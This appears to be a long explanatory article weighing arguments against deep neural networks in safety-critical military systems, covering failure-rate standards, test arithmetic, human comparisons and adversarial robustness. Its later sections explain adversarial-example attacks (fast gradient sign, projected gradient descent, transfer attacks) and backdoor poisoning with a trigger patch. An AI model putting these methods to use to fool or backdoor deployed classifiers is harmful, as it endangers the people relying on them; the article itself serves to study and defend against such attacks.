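# The case against deep neural networks in safety-critical military AI, and the proposed alternatives

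## What the argument claims and who makes it

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets from data. Armed forces use these networks to find vehicles in camera images, tell drones from birds on radar and help run uncrewed boats. Some engineers, defence analysts and companies hold that the networks should not be used in safety-critical military systems, whose failure can harm people, property or the environment. They argue that an opponent can deliberately fool a network, that training the same network twice produces two systems that behave differently, and that the people who depend on a network cannot see how it reached its answer. Several recommend using another kind of software instead. Much of the dispute is about whether that software can do the same work.

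### How a network works and how training sets its weights

An artificial neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns every negative value into zero. A layer consists of many such units, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels enters the network as 10,000 numbers. If the first layer has 1,000 units and each takes in every pixel, that layer has ten million weights. The last layer produces one score for each possible label, say "tank", "lorry" and "no vehicle", and the software reports the label with the highest score.

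Different layers of a deep neural network come to respond to different features. Chen (2019), in *AI Researcher Offers Insight on Promise, Pitfalls of Machine Learning*, a US Naval Research Laboratory press release, gives the example of a picture of a dog, where the lowest layers respond to pixel values, the next ones to edges, and higher layers to combinations of edges that make up a nose.

Training usually starts from random weights. The program feeds in an image for which a person has already supplied the correct label, and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the network's scores depart from that label. For every weight *w* it then works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss *L*, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

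new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is the step size. The program repeats this over all the images, usually many times, until the loss stops falling. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are first trained the same way, except that a hidden word in a sentence replaces the label.

Training does not require the network to use the features a person would use. Any pattern that separates the labels in the training data will lower the loss, and some of those patterns do not hold in other data. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. Mary Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, gives the example of a driverless car on a road where snow hides part of the lane markings. The edges in the image no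 longer match the patterns from training, so the software loses the lane, while a human driver infers where the line must run. The usual remedy is to collect more pictures of snowy roads. Cummings doubts that this can continue indefinitely, because each new sensor, and each new condition it is used in, requires new data. Distribution shift can occur without any action by an enemy, so it is a separate problem from deliberate deception.

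### The three military jobs

In a compendium of its own AI systems, the French defence and aerospace group Thales (2026) describes products now on offer for each of the three jobs. The performance figures therefore come from the seller.

The job that gets most attention is automatic target recognition, in which software detects and labels objects such as vehicles in sensor data. Thales's Talios pod, a camera unit for the Rafale fighter, runs such software on board, and the company says it finds targets 100 times faster than a manual search. The crew then confirms what the object is and decides whether to fire. Thales also uses deep learning in air-defence radars to distinguish small drones from birds and other slow-moving objects.

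The next job is controlling vehicles. Pathmaster, a mine-hunting system, includes an uncrewed boat whose software plans its course and avoids other traffic in real time. Thales lists neural networks among the technologies in the system as a whole. The last job is advising commanders. CoSITA, which land forces are trying out, merges video from several drones into one tactical picture, predicts where threats will move next and raises an alarm.

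A mistake has different consequences in each case. If the Talios software labels a lorry as a missile launcher, a crew member still has a chance to notice. If a boat turns the wrong way in heavy traffic, there is less time for anyone to step in. A commander who works from a merged picture may never look at the raw video that would expose the error.

The jobs also differ in what the software receives. A photograph arrives as thousands or millions of numbers, none of which means anything alone. A flight controller may need only a dozen, such as speed, altitude and distance to the nearest obstacle, each with a name and a unit. People can write sensible rules about altitude, but nobody has managed to write good ones about individual pixels. A method that steers an aircraft well may therefore be no use for recognising a tank, and evidence from one job does not automatically apply to another.

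### The argument in four steps

The people who make the case seldom lay it out formally. In its fullest version it runs as follows.

1. A safety-critical military system must withstand deliberate attack, behave consistently and be usable by people who are not AI specialists.
2. Deep neural networks fail on each of these counts.
3. Other methods pass on each count while doing the same job.
4. So armed forces should use the other methods.

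Critics of neural networks often leave premise 3 unstated. They list the faults of networks and then name a preferred method, as if those faults established the method's merits. Without premise 3, the argument supports only the much weaker conclusion that networks should not do these jobs unaided. An armed force could respond by leaving the job to people, having a person check the network, surrounding the network with safeguards, or going without the capability. Premise 3 also requires that the alternative both avoid the faults of networks and be able to do the job. A short list of hand-written rules might be perfectly consistent and easy to read but still be unable to find a camouflaged vehicle in a photograph.

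Premise 2 combines three charges, each of which can be true or false regardless of the other two. A network might always give the same answer to the same input and still be consistently fooled by a painted pattern. Engineers might find a way to train networks that are very hard to fool without making the weights any easier to read. Readability can even reduce security, since an enemy who obtains readable rules for spotting a missile launcher also learns what to hide.

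The charge of inconsistency covers two properties. Inference is repeatable if a trained model always gives the same output for the same input. Training is repeatable if the same data and code always produce the same trained model. An image classifier with fixed weights can have repeatable inference without repeatable training, so showing that two training runs produce different models does not show that the fielded system will give different outputs for the same input.

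Those who do defend premise 3 rely on the distinction between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. An interpretable model is one whose structure a person can read and follow, such as the rule "if the contact is descending and faster than 250 metres per second, label it a missile; otherwise refer it to the operator". An officer can see why this rule labelled a contact a missile and can object to the 250 threshold. A post-hoc explanation is something weaker, an account of an opaque model's answer that a separate method produces afterwards, for instance by colouring the parts of a picture that most influenced the label.

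Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a written specification for all inputs in a stated range. Suppose the specification for an uncrewed aircraft is that the controller must never command a descent below 150 metres. A test team can try a million combinations of speed, heading and altitude and still miss the one that causes a crash. A proof covers every combination in the range, but it covers only what the specification mentions, and someone has to be able to write that specification. An altitude rule is easy to write, but "label every tank as a tank" is very hard to specify because no one has an exact definition of a tank in terms of pixel values. Formal verification therefore suits vehicle control much better than target recognition.

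### The proponents

Thales, which sells an alternative to deep learning, makes a version of the argument that criticises deep learning for opacity but leaves out deliberate attack and inconsistency. Its announcement, *Introducing the Artificial Intelligence Toolkit that makes AI simple for critical decision-making*, says that deep learning often lacks transparency and explainability, which makes it "unsuitable" for defence, aerospace and healthcare. Thales says its own toolkit is transparent, can be formally verified and matches the performance of other AI methods. The toolkit builds on genetic fuzzy trees, which are trees of small, readable rule systems tuned by an evolutionary search. Nick Ernest, the Thales engineer who devised the method, goes further in another version of the announcement, where Thales quotes him as saying that fuzzy trees can be formally verified or certified "whereas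 other methods cannot".

Thales has a clear commercial interest in this argument. It bought the method's inventor, the start-up Psibernetix, in 2018, and it sells licences for the toolkit. Thales' *AI toolkit for civil and military critical decisions* advertises the product for air defence, collaborative combat and fighters. But Thales also says that its air-defence radars use deep learning, so it has a commercial interest in that technology too. If deep learning were unsuitable for all defence uses, Thales would have to withdraw some of its own products. The charge makes more sense as a claim about particular functions, which the company does not specify. Its evidence also does not show that the method performs as well as neural networks, because the announcement cites a simulated air-combat project from 2016 in which the software beat experienced human pilots.

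In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, written for the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, Vincent Carchidi (2026) makes a more cautious case for a different alternative, neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or planning. He argues that a system fit for safety-critical use must be accurate and give the same output for the same input, and that people may also need to interpret its outputs, audit how it produced them and intervene in its internal workings. He holds that today's most capable models fall short of this, and he cites a National Academies report for the view that statistical learning alone cannot close the gap in reliability. Most of his evidence concerns language models, so it applies only in part to an image classifier on a targeting pod, which does a narrower job and does not compose its answers word by word.

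Carchidi argues for funding a search for a method that would make premise 3 true. He asks the US government to coordinate about $1.5 billion of research over five years, beginning with $200 million in the first. He does not claim that his alternative already works, and he calls neuro-symbolic AI "a long shot" comparable to neural networks before their rise. In an earlier article, Forecast International's *Where Is Artificial Intelligence in Defense Heading?*, he gave it his "tentative vote" for defence use and expected years of further work. He is an analyst at Forecast International, a defence market research firm, has no product of this kind to sell, and states that his views are his own.

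He also answers several objections, two of which bear directly on the argument. The first is that networks will always make errors, so engineers should isolate them from the rest of the system. Carchidi replies that a component with too many errors endangers everything connected to it, while one so isolated that its errors cannot matter contributes little. This overlooks a design in which a network does most of the steering and a simple separate check blocks only the commands that would cause a collision. The network's work could then matter without its worst errors getting through. The second objection is that neural networks are improving and will meet the standard in time. He answers that the sums he proposes are small beside private spending on machine learning, so hybrids are worth paying for as a hedge even if the optimists turn out to be right.

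Cummings accepts much of the criticism of neural networks but rejects the proposed remedy of combining them with symbolic AI, the older approach in which people write down facts and rules. She is a professor at George Mason University, whose *Mary (Missy) Cummings* profile records eleven years as a naval officer and military pilot and a later post as senior safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator. In her 2021 article, which promotes no product, she argues that machine learning builds its picture of the world from sensor data and cannot use context and expectation to fill gaps, as people do when a situation becomes uncertain. In her view, symbolic AI cannot do this either. She therefore concludes that fusing the two will "not fundamentally solve the brittleness problem", and here she disagrees outright with Carchidi.

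Cummings recommends substantial human supervision and a much stricter standard for when a technology counts as mature. She uses NASA's scale of nine technology readiness levels, on which level 6 means that a prototype has worked in a relevant environment and level 7 that it has worked in a realistic one. She placed the driverless cars of the time at level 6 because they had performed mostly on sunny, well-marked roads. She does not demand perfection, since that could rule out useful systems such as slow shuttles in protected areas. Her later paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) calls for a moratorium on generative AI in weapons, and Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) presents her as urging the designers of autonomous systems to heed the hard lessons of aviation.

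Ranjeev Mittu of the US Naval Research Laboratory supports two of the three charges. He told Chen that changing a small number of pixels can make a network mistake a dog for a rabbit, and that there is little visibility into why a network decides as it does. He gave the example of a threat-detection system on a ship's bridge that labels a small object on the horizon as a fast attack craft. The officer on watch has to decide whether to believe it, knowing that a few uncertain pixels can mislead the software. Mittu concluded that deep networks are one tool among several, that designers should combine techniques, and that a person may always have to check high-risk decisions. He did not call for a ban. The laboratory is a public body with no rival product to sell, though his team researches the kind of combination he recommends.

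Robert Richbourg urges similar caution in *Deep Learning* (2018), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, and recounts some history that complicates premise 3. In the 1980s, companies and governments had great hopes for expert systems, programs made of readable if-then rules. The computer maker DEC used one to configure customers' orders, reportedly saving up to $25 million a year. After seven years the system contained more than 6,200 rules, and although a person could still read any single rule, the system as a whole had become extremely difficult to change.

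### The case for keeping deep networks

The most direct reply comes from Renaud Allioux (2019), an executive at Preligens, a French firm then trading as Earthcube that sells neural image analysis to defence customers. He published a defence of deep networks in critical applications one day before the Naval Research Laboratory's release. Allioux concedes that very few tasks strictly need a deep network, but argues that image recognition is one of them and that "nothing remotely close" exists for it. He points to AlexNet, an early deep network that beat its competitors on a standard image-recognition contest by more than 15 per cent, and to DeepFace, which in 2014 scored 97.35 per cent on a face-recognition test where people scored 97.5. Decision trees and fuzzy logic, he says, perform worse and generalise poorly. He therefore denies the second half of premise 3, that the alternatives do the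 same job. Shield AI (2019), a US company that sells autonomy software to the military, makes the related point that deep networks keep improving with more data, while other approaches tend to level off.

Allioux answers the charge of opacity with testing. If the test images represent the conditions of use, he writes, good results prove that the network performs well within that "domain", and other methods can warn the user when a new image falls outside it. This is a reasonable answer to ordinary distribution shift, provided the warning works, but a weaker one to an enemy, who can search for inputs that the tests did not cover and that raise no warning. He also recommends heat maps, which show where in a picture the network found its evidence. These are post-hoc explanations, and Thales' *Genetic Fuzzy Tree AI toolkit for critical decisions* objects to all such explanations because most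 of them rely on a second system to explain the first.

The underlying disagreement is about what networks learn. Allioux says a network trained on satellite images learns what a plane is: that it has wings, a fuselage and a tail, and can be any colour. Cummings says the network learns mathematical relationships between edges that happen to go with the label. The two accounts predict different behaviour when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar way, and Cummings cites experiments in which software failed to recognise known objects in odd poses, such as a motorcycle lying on its side after an accident.

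The two sellers disagree about fuzzy logic. Allioux ranks it among the inferior methods, while Thales says its fuzzy trees perform as well as any other method. But his figures come from photographs, and the Thales demonstration involved flying simulated aircraft. Neither company reports comparing fuzzy trees with deep networks on the same task, so each could be right about the task it tested.

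## How reliable a military system has to be

The argument's first premise is that a safety-critical military system must withstand attack, behave consistently and be usable by non-specialists. Every system fails sometimes, so the premise also needs a limit on how often the system may fail, and safety engineers have long experience of setting such limits.

### Tolerable failure rates

Engineers measure risk by combining how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report by a committee of US researchers, counts a system as safe if its risk is below the level society will tolerate. That level depends on how the system is used, and the committee notes that it differs for the same aircraft between airline and military service.

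Many industries turn this idea into safety integrity levels, which are bands of tolerable failure rate that get stricter as the consequences of failure get worse. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares these bands across industries. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety equipment, a device that acts only occasionally may fail about once in ten uses at the lowest level and once in 10,000 at the highest. For equipment that runs continuously, engineers count failures per hour instead. Aviation's limits range from one failure in a thousand hours for minor functions to one in a billion hours for functions whose failure would be catastrophic.

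In Lohn's aviation examples, fly-by-wire controls, autopilots and missile launch fall in the two strictest levels, while weapons targeting and anti-missile defence fall in the two below. So even aviation standards allow targeting software to be less reliable than the software that keeps the aircraft in the air.

Carmakers set a system's required safety level by judging how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily a driver could control it. Unintended airbag deployment belongs in the strictest level and a failure of both rear lights in the most lenient. The software can therefore be less reliable if a human can step in, but this doesn't apply to a drone that has lost its radio link, because its operator can no longer take over.

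The levels apply to whole functions, and a function can be more reliable than its parts. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in a thousand encounters. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million encounters.

### What US and UK rules require

The main US military standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, sets no failure rate for software. Engineers assign each hazard a severity and a probability, and a matrix combines the two into a level of risk. For software, they replace the probability with a judgement of how much control the program has over the hardware. The standard's reason, which Lohn quotes, is that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". That judgement and the severity together determine the minimum checks the developer must carry out, according to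 LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools.

The Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) was still the current edition of the standard in mid-2026. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a May 2026 supplement to its safety rules, still relies on the standard's risk levels. A speaker at a 2023 conference of the NDIA, a US defence industry association, pointed out that the standard contained no guidance on AI. According to slides from another NDIA event, a working group had found 62 gaps of all kinds in the standard by 2024, and the Air Force was preparing to draft a successor if the group recommended one.

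The US rule that deals most directly with AI in weapons is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires realistic testing, evidence that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. The directive supports the premise that a system must resist attack, but its usability requirement is weaker than the premise's, because a trained operator may know a good deal about the system. It specifies no numerical failure rate.

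More detailed guidance is recent. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists a new instruction on operational testing in December 2024 and a non-binding guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems during development in February 2025. In 2024 the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command was still adapting its risk assessments to AI, according to a webinar presentation, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024). Congress has since passed a defence act with measures on a framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models and on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

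Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. British practice relies on the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer has to show that the remaining risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. This too is a judgement about a particular system, and an assessor could accept quite different failure rates for a mine-hunting boat and a missile.

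### How far networks fall short

Lohn compared these limits with the error rates of the best image classifiers of 2020. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the leading networks' first guess was right in just under 90 per cent of cases, and the right label was among their top five guesses in just under 100 per cent. Even by the second measure, the networks failed more than once in 100 uses, which meets only the lowest level for occasional use.

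The gap is much wider for systems in continuous use. A camera system that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. The most lenient numerical limit in aviation is one failure in a thousand hours. To meet it, the camera system could make only one error in 36 million decisions, an accuracy of about 99.999997 per cent. The most lenient limit for cars is a thousand times stricter.

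This calculation counts every wrong label as a system failure, which is too strict for most designs. Software that tracks a vehicle through 50 frames of video can misread one frame without harm, as long as errors aren't clustered. But a network that gets one image in 50 wrong is still far from reliable enough for military use, and Lohn concluded that reliability was a more immediate problem for AI than testing.

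The National Academies committee, whose report Carchidi cites, reached a similar view five years later. It compared an image-recognition accuracy of 95 per cent with a requirement of 99.99999999 per cent and called the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The stated requirement has one nine too many, because the committee's target is one failure in a billion, or 99.9999999 per cent. The committee gives the correct figure in its summary, where it compares it with an accuracy of 97.0 per cent.

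A more serious problem with the comparison is that the 95 per cent is measured per image, while one in a billion is, in aviation, a rate per hour. The National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* adds a third reading, in which the system is free of errors 99.9999999 per cent of the time. Converting between these measures requires knowing how many images the system handles in an hour and how many of its errors are dangerous. For a missile seeker that makes a single classification per launch, the strictest limit per use in IEC 61508 is a fairer standard. An error rate of 5 per cent is 500 times that limit, but 50 million times a limit of one in a billion. The error rate is too high by either standard, but the one-in-a-billion limit exaggerates the gap for many military functions.

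The 2025 report is also a poor guide to how much accuracy has improved since Lohn wrote. Its 97.0 per cent figure comes from a 2019 paper and matches the top-five scores Lohn had already reported. Networks have, however, become more versatile. The committee says that foundation models, which are very large networks trained on huge datasets and then adapted to particular jobs, could be valuable where conditions vary. But it adds that their size has made it virtually impossible to trace the causes of their errors, and judges that they still fall short of safety standards.

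The proposed remedy has changed more. The committee recommends building systems that stay safe when the network is wrong, for instance by adding radar to a camera or by having the network flag uncertain outputs. It does not recommend waiting for a network accurate enough to be trusted alone, or giving up networks. This supports the conclusion that networks should not do safety-critical jobs unaided, but not the proposal to replace them with another method.

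### How many trials it takes

Suppose a developer claims to have a network that is reliable enough. Testers can check the claim by running it many times and counting failures. Let *p* be the true probability of failure on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

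(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A clean run of 3,000 trials therefore supports a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and nothing stronger.

| Failure rate to show | Clean trials needed | Time if each trial is one image, at ten a second | Time if each trial is one hour of use |
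|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 minutes | 125 days |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3.5 days | about 340 years |
| Below 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 9.5 years | about 340,000 years |

The short times in the third column are misleading because successive frames of a video show nearly the same scene, so 3,000 of them may amount to only a few independent trials. A single failure also raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester then needs roughly 4,700 trials to support the claim of one in 1,000. The count applies only to one fixed system, so if the developer retrains the network to correct the failure, the old trials no longer show how the new version will behave.

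In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zhao, Banks and colleagues combine tr results with evidence from the design stage, such as proofs that small changes to an input cannot alter the network's answer. The team included two scientists from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The design evidence gives the assessor some initial confidence that the failure rate is low, and each trial without a failure adds to it. To avoid overconfidence, the method uses the most pessimistic starting belief that fits the evidence. It can reduce the amount of testing, but only if the initial confidence is justified.

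This arithmetic also applies to other systems. A fuzzy rule tree with no failures in 3,000 trials has the same upper bound on its failure rate, one in 1,000. But with ordinary software, reviewers can also read the code and look for faults that the tests missed. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), by a separate National Academies committee, points out that such reviews provide little evidence about a neural network, because its behaviour depends on billions of trained numbers. A readable alternative could therefore need fewer trials to reach the same confidence, provided that reviewers can follow it and say what correct behaviour would be.

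### When an enemy chooses the inputs

The 3/*n* rule depends on testers drawing their trials in the same way that inputs will arise in use. Zhao and colleagues make this explicit in their definition of the failure rate, which in simpler notation is

failure rate = Σ *P*(*x*) × *e*(*x*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability that input *x* occurs in use, and *e*(*x*) is 1 if the network gets that input wrong and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all possible inputs. A change in *P* can raise the failure rate even when the network stays the same.

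A network that mislabels one ordinary vehicle image in a million has a 99.7 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials without an error. But if an enemy discovers a paint pattern that triggers one of these rare errors and applies it to every tank, the network will mislabel almost every image of those tanks. Such images are adversarial examples, inputs that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets them wrong. The trial results would still be accurate for ordinary images, but the network would now be classifying images of painted tanks, which the trials did not cover.

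The failures are also not independent. Once a pattern fools the network, the enemy will use it again, so one failure makes the next more likely. If a whole fleet carries the same network, every aircraft has the same weakness. Lohn observes that human operators differ from one another, which gives some protection against the whole force making the same mistake. Adding a second network may not restore that protection, because the National Academies committee on defence software noted that crafted inputs often fool several networks trained on different data. The one-in-a-million figure for two independent sensors does not hold against an opponent who can defeat both with the same trick.

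Lohn treats vulnerability to attack as partly separate from certification. He points out that anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid from one, yet nobody calls cars brittle for that reason, and society relies on the law to deter the attacker. This works for cars, but in war the attacker is part of the normal environment, and Directive 3000.09 treats adaptive adversaries that way.

In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School report, Kroll and Berzins (2022) argue that engineers can often guarantee that a system is safe if certain conditions hold, but that an enemy will try to break them. The system therefore needs a run-time monitor to detect when the conditions no longer hold, and a fallback such as action by the crew, a backup system or a hardware safety interlock.

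Average accuracy can mislead even when no enemy interferes. Kroll and Berzins give the example of software that searches the sea for periscopes. If 100 images in a million contain a periscope, a program that always answers "no periscope" is right 99.99 per cent of the time but useless, because it never finds one. They recommend measuring errors separately for each kind of case that matters. Testers then need enough examples of each kind, but wartime images of enemy periscopes are scarce.

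People and older machines can be deceived too. A decoy can fool a gunner, and jamming can blind a radar that has no neural network in it. Engineers therefore can't give a fixed failure rate under attack for any of them, so the lack of one is not a fault specific to neural networks. Engineers can still ask how much effort a successful attack takes.

### The comparison with human crews

The main objection to strict reliability targets is that the people or equipment a military system replaces or assists already make mistakes. If a network identifies vehicles more accurately than a tired gunner, rejecting it because it makes more than one error in a billion would lead to more deaths. Lohn partly agrees, writing that ImageNet classifiers already beat people on the ImageNet test and that an error rate of one in a million across diverse objects may be an unfair goal. The committee that found the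 reliability gap also found that machine learning matches or exceeds human performance in many tasks.

The objection is right about the target. An armed force that accepts human error in identifying vehicles has no good reason to require a billion error-free hours from software that does the same job. But it still has to show that the software is better, and better under the conditions in which the force will use it. Several comparisons have come out differently once conditions changed:

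- In speech recognition, Lohn cites tests of the Deep Speech 2 network on clear recordings of newspaper text, where it got 3.1 per cent of words wrong and people got 5.0 per cent wrong. On real recordings with background noise, the network's error rate was 21.6 per cent and people's was 11.8.
- In drone racing, a network-controlled drone beat a Swiss champion by half a second. The National Academies committee reports that human champions won easily after the organisers altered the track slightly.

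Neither case shows that networks collapse outside their training data. Lohn tested five image networks on 1,000 pictures that he had blurred, darkened, partly covered or otherwise degraded in ten ways, and their accuracy usually declined gradually. He took this as evidence against calling networks brittle. But he did not test people on the same pictures. The distortions were also not designed to deceive, so the results apply more to bad weather and poor cameras than to camouflage.

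When a person stays in charge, testers need to compare a crew that works with the network to a crew that works alone, rather than the network to the person, because crews behave differently when they work with a network. Kroll and Berzins warn that supervisors of automated systems often become inattentive, rely on the machine too much and lose skill from lack of practice. A network that outperforms the average gunner could still make a good gunner worse, but one with a high error rate could help if its mistakes are easy to spot and differ from the gunner's own.

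Certification gives human operators an advantage that software does not yet have. Pilots qualify through examinations and supervised hours, and aircraft procedures and backup equipment allow for human mistakes. Lohn thought that licensing AI in the same way was a promising idea but did not expect it to happen soon.

A fair comparison also needs records of how often crews and fielded systems fail now. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a Pentagon programme to report and analyse AI incidents, which a US House subcommittee proposed in May 2026. The programme could supply failure counts for AI systems in real use, but testers would still need comparable figures for crews working without them.

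## How adversarial attacks work and how well networks can be defended

Networks that classify images are vulnerable to attack mainly because they take in thousands of numbers at once. If an attacker changes every number slightly, each in the direction that favours a wrong label, the label can flip while the picture looks the same to a person. After more than a decade of research, the best defences stop most attacks on small test images when the changes stay within a small, fixed limit, but they make the network somewhat less accurate on unaltered images.

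### Why small changes can flip an answer

The simplest case is a model with no hidden layers. It takes a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each between 0 for black and 1 for white, multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the 10,000 products. If the total is above zero, it labels the picture "tank", and otherwise "no vehicle". Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. To hide a tank, an attacker lowers each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0. A change of 0.01 is about two and a half steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, which few people would notice.

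Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, because about half raise the score and half lower it. The typical net effect is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. A picture with a score of 0.5 would therefore keep a positive score under practically any random noise of this strength, but the attack would lower its score to −0.5.

With *n* inputs, the worst-case change is √*n* times as effective as a random one, which is 100 times for this picture and about 3.5 times for a flight controller with a dozen inputs. An attacker therefore gains much less from finding the worst-case change to a controller's inputs, although a controller with large weights can still react sharply to a small error in one reading. The same arithmetic applies to any model that adds up many small contributions, whether or not it is a neural network.

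A deep network is not a single sum, but over a small enough region it behaves roughly like one. The attacker needs to know which way to move each pixel, and can find out with the same calculus that trained the network. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss *L*. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

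Here *x* is the original image, *x*′ is the altered image, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so every pixel's value rises or falls by exactly ε. In the linear example, this is the attack described above.

Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the slopes each time. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the attacker starts from a small random change, takes a signed step, and then trims any pixel change that exceeds the limit. This method is called projected gradient descent, and most modern tests use some form of it.

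Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, measured how large a change such attacks need. The average change was 0.089 per pixel across 900 attacks on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and 0.0107 across 112 attacks on a network for ImageNet photographs, which contain roughly 200 times as many numbers. The two networks differ in other ways too, but the smaller average is consistent with the larger input size, since an attacker who can change more numbers can succeed with a smaller change to each.

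### What the attacker knows and can change

Any claim about robustness depends on a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, can change and wants. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which an attack succeeds if it finds a change δ, of size at most ε, that makes the network mislabel the image. The two main measures of size are L∞, the largest change to any one number in the image, and L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attack on the linear model has an L∞ size of 0.01 and an L2 size of 1.0. Most tests count any wrong label as a success, but an attacker may want a particular one, such as "ambulance" for a missile launcher.

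In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate the slopes directly. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone might be able to extract the weights from it. A black-box attack is done without the weights. In one kind, the attacker sends the network many altered images, observes its scores and keeps the alterations that reduce the score of the correct label. This works against an online service that answers anyone's queries, but an enemy can seldom see a fielded weapon's scores.

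An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without any contact with the target. The attacker trains a substitute network on similar data, runs a white-box attack on it, and uses the resulting image against the target. This works because one crafted input often fools several networks, as the National Academies committee on defence software noted. Keeping the target's weights secret therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

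Attackers can also poison the training data by adding or altering examples before the network is trained. They might put a small yellow square on a few hundred pictures of tanks and label them "lorry". The trained network would classify ordinary tanks correctly and pass its acceptance tests, but would misclassify any tank with a yellow square as a lorry. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's design, only to get examples into the training data, which is plausible when a developer collects images from the internet or buys labels from a contractor. Defences against small pixel changes don't address this, because the network has learned the false association from its training data.

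White-box tests on digital images give the attacker too much control by letting them set each pixel separately. An enemy in the field usually has to change the object or the scene instead, and the change must still work from different distances and angles. The tests are also too strict when they allow only small pixel changes, because camouflage doesn't have to be invisible and a painted pattern can exceed that limit.

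### Competing explanations

The linear arithmetic explains how tiny changes add up, but not why training leaves so many wrong answers only a small change away. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90 per cent confidence. They repeated this many times and measured the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied.

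The set of images that the network confidently assigned to a class, such as "cat", extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20, depending on the measure. Because the network's "cat" set extends in almost every direction, a photograph of a dog is likely to lie close to some part of it. Using a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid, the researchers calculated that the expected squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. They then tested 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attack better, though even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than real photographs.

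However, the comparison with people is uneven because the researchers obtained the network's figure from images that a search built out of noise, and the human figure from ordinary photographs. People recognise cats in cartoons, sketches and badly corrupted pictures, so the set of images a person would call a cat must vary in more ways than the photographs do. The correlation across 18 networks is better evidence, but it doesn't show that lower dimension causes robustness.

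Ilyas and colleagues offered another explanation in 2019. They argued that networks learn faint patterns in the data that predict the label well but that people do not use, and that an attacker can reverse these patterns without changing anything a person would notice. In their best-known experiment, they altered photographs until a network mistook each for another class, relabelled them with that wrong class, and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified many unaltered photographs correctly, so the faint patterns must have carried real information about the classes.

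This account explains transfer better than geometry alone does, because two networks trained on similar data will find the same faint patterns. It also implies that the weakness comes partly from the task, since any method that learns from raw pixels and is rewarded only for accuracy could pick up the same patterns. The two accounts are compatible. Bell's thesis explores a third, the "dimpled manifold" hypothesis of Shamir and colleagues, which holds that the boundary between classes runs very close to the real images and bends slightly around each one. None of the three has replaced the others.

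### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is to attack the network during training and teach it the correct label for the altered images. Mathematically, the developer solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

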